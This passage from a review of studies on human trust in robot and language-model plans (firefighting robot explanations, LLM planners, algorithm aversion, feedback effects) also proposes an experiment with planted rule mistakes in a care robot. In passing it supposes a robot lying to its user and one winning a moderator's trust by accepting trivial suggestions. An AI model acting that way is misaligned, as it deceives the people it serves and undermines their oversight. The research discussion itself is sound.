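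The paper is a plan for a study and has no results. Frank's robot also differs from the one in the game, because it gains nothing by lying to him. If it behaves badly, the fault lies in its rules or its planning model, so moral trust in it is largely trust in the people who wrote them.

*The influence of robot explanations on human-robot teamwork for firefighting* (Wu, 2024), a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, measured both kinds of trust. Forty students each supervised a simulated robot called Brutus as it searched a burning office floor for 11 injured people. Brutus estimated how morally sensitive each decision was, made the less sensitive ones itself and passed the others to the student. All the students saw a graph of what had contributed to the estimate. Half of them also got a contrastive explanation, which showed how the circumstances would have to change for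 a decision to pass from the robot to the student, or the reverse.

Afterwards, the students answered eight questions about the robot's capacity and eight about its morality, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Without contrast | With contrast | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity trust | 5.38 | 5.82 | .029 |
| Moral trust | 5.05 | 5.39 | .55 |

Wu concludes that the contrastive explanations raised capacity trust but had no significant effect on moral trust. However, the increases were similar, at 0.44 points for capacity trust and 0.34 for moral trust. The increase in moral trust was far from statistically significant mainly because moral ratings varied widely among the students who saw no contrast. The results are compatible with no effect on moral trust, but also with a larger effect than the one on capacity trust.

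The result for capacity trust is also weaker than it looks. The published statistics fit a one-sided test for paired measurements, but the students were in two separate groups. A two-sided test for separate groups, based on the published averages, gives a p-value of about .06.

Even a larger study of this kind might not find much change in moral trust, because the explanations were about who should decide, not which decision was right. Students who saw the explanations overruled the robot less often, although the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = .092). Wu suggests that they may have understood the robot better. They may also have become complacent, and the study didn't record which of the robot's decisions should have been overruled.

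Kasenberg and colleagues recruited 90 people online to ask about trust in their shopping robot, and analysed answers from 89. Each participant read five short conversations between a person and the robot, then rated three statements on a five-point scale: "I understand what the robot is trying to communicate", "I understand how the robot makes decisions" and "I trust this robot's ability to obey norms in a principled way".

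One group read the robot's actual explanations. A second group read vague ones, such as "The alternative would have broken more important rules." A third read explanations with the same content as the robot's, but with the logical formulas translated literally into ungrammatical English ("always not leave the store and holding the glasses and not bought the glasses").

The type of explanation affected all three ratings, including trust (F(2,86) = 5.70, p = .005). People who read the robot's actual explanations trusted it more than those who read the garbled ones (p = .004), which is unsurprising because few people would trust a robot that they couldn't understand. The comparison with the vague explanations is more informative because those were readable, and that difference in trust just missed statistical significance (p = .060). The actual explanations scored clearly higher on clarity and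 understanding than both alternatives.

The statement about trust also combines ability with morality. A participant could agree that the robot obeys its norms in a principled way and still think they are the wrong norms. Since the robot always followed its rules as well as possible, participants had no reason to distrust its account of them. More trust is always better in such a study, so the researchers couldn't have detected misplaced trust.

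### Judging plans that may be wrong

To find misplaced trust, researchers have to show people some incorrect plans. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) showed 30 people correct and incorrect plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms in its two grippers. Participants judged two plans from each of four planners. A conventional planner was always right, while three that used a language model, GPT-4o, were right half the time. One of the three gave only a plan, another added an explanation, and the third let participants ask for a revision. Participants earned a bonus for accepting correct plans and rejecting incorrect ones.

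| Planner | Plans judged correctly | Trust at the end (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional planner | 88% | 6.27 |
| Language model | 76% | 3.85 |
| Language model with explanation | 88% | not significantly different from the plain language model |
| Language model with revision | 69% | 4.45 |

Explanations improved people's judgement of the language model's plans (p = .020) without raising their trust in the model. This is what calibrated trust would look like. Half the plans were wrong, so people who learned to tell good plans from bad ones had no reason to trust the model more overall.

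However, the explanations revealed the right decision. A typical one said that the plan was wrong because the robot had failed to move a particular ball. Participants read this before they accepted or rejected the plan, whereas with the plain language model they had to decide before they found out whether the plan worked. It is more surprising that participants who read the explanations still made the wrong decision in about one case in eight. The explanations were also written by hand, and a real planner might not have detected that its plan was wrong.

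With the option to revise, participants showed slightly higher trust and slightly worse judgement than with the plain language model, but neither difference was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed that a revised plan must be a corrected one, although the same model produced the revision and could easily get it wrong again. Participants could only choose which of two lines the model should start revising from, and couldn't say what they wanted it to change.

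People had much more control in a larger study, *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025). The researchers recruited 347 people and analysed data from 248, who used an assistant based on GPT-3.5 for six everyday tasks. The assistant's initial plans were flawed for three tasks (exchanging currency, paying off a credit card and booking a television repair) and correct for the other three (setting an alarm, booking flights and arranging a trip to Japan).

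About half the participants could add, delete, split and rewrite steps in the plan, and the others had to use it unchanged. Independently of this, about half could supervise the assistant as it carried out each step, while the rest had to let it run. After seeing or editing a plan, everybody answered yes or no to whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome. He and colleagues counted a "yes" as calibrated if experts gave the final plan the top mark for quality, and a "no" if they gave it a lower mark.

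| | Participants couldn't edit the plan | Participants could edit the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated trust, all six tasks | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Calibrated trust, three flawed plans | 0.03 to 0.21 | 0.07 to 0.27 |
| Calibrated trust, three correct plans | 0.81 to 0.97 | 0.75 to 0.90 |
| Average quality of plans (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 3.6 to 3.7 |

An average of 0.50 means that people did no better than if they had trusted every plan, because half the plans were good. In fact, they trusted nearly every plan. In the groups that could edit, some good plans got worse, and the paper's totals imply that a person who trusted every plan there would have scored about 0.46. Compared with that score, editing may have made people very slightly more discerning, but hardly enough to matter.

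Editing had a significant effect on calibrated trust only in the alarm task, and the effect was negative. People who could edit this plan also lowered its quality, from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8, and the assistant then set the alarm correctly less often. Some of them presumably made the plan worse and trusted the result. In the currency task, the original plan combined two transactions in one step, and the assistant never completed both unless somebody split them. When people could edit the plan, it succeeded in 10% to 13% of cases.

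Of the 121 people who could edit the assistant's plans, 104 changed at least one. But editing made the tasks more mentally demanding and frustrating, and left people less confident in the plans. One participant who found the planning difficult "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". The main problem, He and colleagues think, was that the plans looked right even when they weren't, because they were neatly structured and covered most of what people had asked for.

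The study's results also depend heavily on what researchers count as right. The credit card plan got only three out of five for quality, so anyone who trusted it counted as having misplaced trust. Yet the assistant paid the bill correctly 78% of the time when it ran the plan without help. The trip plan got full marks, but without supervision the assistant usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, and it succeeded only 6% of the time. He and colleagues also asked people whether they trusted the outcome after the assistant had carried out the plan. Calibrated trust was higher on this measure, at around 0.65, but supervising the assistant made no significant difference to it.

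### Does having a say create trust?

Making suggestions might raise or lower people's trust in a robot. They may trust a decision more simply because they had a say in it, or they may trust the robot less because their suggestions reveal the robot's mistakes.

The evidence for the first comes mostly from forecasting. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) had people choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm, with money at stake. Participants were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even by very small amounts, and they made better forecasts as a result.

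In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with 280 people, who predicted how many bicycles a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour. They could use a model whose predictions were off by 80 bicycles on average. Some had to take its predictions unchanged, some could adjust each one by up to 50 bicycles, and others could change them freely. About half the participants also saw graphs of how the model used the weather, the time and the type of day.

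People who could adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 were significantly more willing to use it than people who couldn't change them. Seeing how the model worked had a smaller effect, which wasn't statistically significant. If the same is true of Frank's robot, letting moderators change a plan may make them more willing to use the robot than explaining the plan would.

If accepting small changes is enough to gain a moderator's trust, a robot could do so by accepting suggestions that don't matter, such as which shoes to bring Frank, without becoming any better at judging plans. In the forecasting studies, people benefited from using the algorithm more because it usually outperformed them. But a moderator who knows Frank well may be better than the robot at judging what would upset him, and relying on it more would then lead to worse decisions.

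There is also substantial evidence that mistakes reduce trust. According to the 2024 review *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, people rely less on an algorithm's advice after they see it make a mistake, even if it still outperforms human judgement. Seeing a single moral mistake might reduce trust even more. Rezaei Khavas and colleagues cite research on how people judge each other, which found that they give more weight to good behaviour when judging competence and to bad behaviour when judging integrity. For example, the moderator may forgive the robot for choosing a slow route to the park, but not for planning to lock Frank out.

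Correcting mistakes may lower trust more than noticing them. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) had people check a system that drew boxes around objects in photographs. Some participants only marked each result as right or wrong, while others had to move the boxes to the right place. Those who corrected the boxes thought the system was less accurate than the others did. Both groups had to look for mistakes, so the difference probably came from the work of correcting them.

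The researchers also told some participants that the system was learning from their feedback, but this had no significant effect on trust or on how accurate participants thought the system was. In a smaller version of the experiment, which the researchers had published as *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), giving feedback lowered trust even when the system improved in response.

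Two further experiments tested feedback that was a matter of opinion, with no single correct answer. A system sorted texts by topic, and participants could change its list of the words that best identified each topic. This time, making changes had no effect on trust or perceived accuracy. Participants in every group came to think the system was getting more accurate, although its accuracy stayed the same. With the photographs, everybody had wrongly thought it was getting worse.

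Both effects may be at work when a moderator argues with Frank's robot. If they roughly cancel out, a study that measures only average trust will find no change, even though some people have become too trusting and others too suspicious. The effect on trust may also depend on how the robot responds. Honeycutt and colleagues cite research on human teams, in which people trusted a leader more if the leader considered their views, and less if the leader ignored views they had given. An ethical robot often has to reject a suggestion that it has considered. Giving a good reason might persuade the moderator that the robot considered the suggestion, but none of these studies tested that.

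### What carries over to moral verdicts

In the studies of forecasts and plans, researchers could check which answers were right by counting the bicycles or seeing where the balls ended up. A verdict from Frank's robot can follow from the planning model and still be wrong if the model leaves out a fact, such as his distress, or gives it the wrong value.

People's tendency to accept a neat, plausible plan probably carries over to ethical robots. A verdict that comes with a principle, a reason and a comparison may look even more trustworthy than a list of steps for exchanging currency. The moderator also gets less feedback than someone exchanging currency, who can check their account the next day. Frank may never find out that the robot lied to him, so misplaced trust could last much longer.

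It is less clear whether the effect of having a say would also occur with the robot. The question of whether the robot has applied its rules correctly has a right answer, like where a box belongs in a photograph, but judging whether the rules are good may feel more like choosing topic words. A moderator who keeps finding misapplied rules could therefore come to underrate the robot, while one who adjusts the values to suit Frank might not. People may also start out trusting the robot less than they would a forecasting model. Bohlen and colleagues cite research in which people were more reluctant to rely on algorithms for subjective or emotional tasks, and when risky decisions raised ethical concerns.

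### An experiment with planted mistakes

No published study seems to have let people make suggestions to an ethical robot and then measured whether they relied on it in the right cases. Researchers could do this with Frank's robot and a few deliberately wrong rules.

All participants would first read a page about what Frank and his family want. It might say that Frank hates being out alone after dark, that nobody should lie to him about his health, and that he likes the robot to ring his daughter. The researchers would use this page to judge which verdicts are right, so they wouldn't have to decide which moral theory is correct. They should test the cases on other people beforehand and keep only the cases where nearly everybody who has read the page agrees on the right verdict.

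The robot's rules would match the page except for three deliberate mistakes. For instance, being out alone after dark could have a value of zero, and ringing the daughter could be marked as bad in itself. The robot would then permit some plans it should forbid and forbid others it should permit. If it made only one of these kinds of mistake, participants could score well just by being strict.

Three of the groups from the proposed test of predictions would be enough for this test. One reads verdicts with fixed explanations, one reads another participant's suggestions and the robot's answers, and one makes suggestions.

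Suppose the robot plans an evening walk, and a participant suggests going in the morning instead. The robot answers that both plans are permissible because neither has any bad effects. A participant who remembers the page should notice that the robot left out Frank's fear of the dark. A participant who only asks about lying would never discover this mistake, so the researchers need to record which planted mistakes came up in each conversation.

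Next, all participants would see the same 20 new verdicts, 14 right and 6 wrong, with two wrong ones for each planted mistake. They would decide whether to let the robot act on each verdict or overrule it, and earn a small bonus for each correct decision. They wouldn't find out which decisions were correct until the end. They would also separately rate "The robot applies its rules correctly," to measure trust in its ability, and "These are the rules I would want for Frank," to measure moral trust.

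The two explanations for how suggestions affect trust predict different results, and so does the possibility that exposed mistakes put people off the robot altogether:

| If this is true | Right verdicts | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Having a say creates trust | People who make suggestions accept more than those who read them | People who make suggestions accept more than those who read them |
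| Suggestions expose particular mistakes | All three groups accept about the same number | People who make or read suggestions accept fewer than those who get fixed explanations |
| Exposed mistakes put people off altogether | People who make or read suggestions accept fewer than those who get fixed explanations | People who make or read suggestions accept fewer than those who get fixed explanations |

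Only the second row describes better calibrated trust. A questionnaire couldn't distinguish it from the third, because average trust might fall in both.

The researchers could then compare the groups by the share of right verdicts people accept minus the share of wrong ones they accept. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups, they would need about 175 people per group, or 525 across all three groups. If scores out of 20 have a standard deviation of two, that is an average difference of 0.6 correct decisions. With 20 people per group, as in the Delft study, the difference would have to be about three times as large for the same chance of detecting it. To compare all three pairs of groups and correct for the number of comparisons, the researchers would need about 235 people per group.

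A study with 525 participants is quite feasible. He and colleagues had to exclude nearly 30% of the people they recruited, so researchers who expect similar losses would need to recruit about 735. Paying each person for half an hour at the same rate as that study, £8.10 an hour, would cost around £3,000, plus bonuses and fees.

The researchers could add one more stage at little extra cost, in which they correct the planted mistakes, tell participants exactly what changed, and ask them to judge ten more verdicts. Participants with calibrated trust should now let the robot ring Frank's daughter and believe it when it permits an evening walk with his neighbour.
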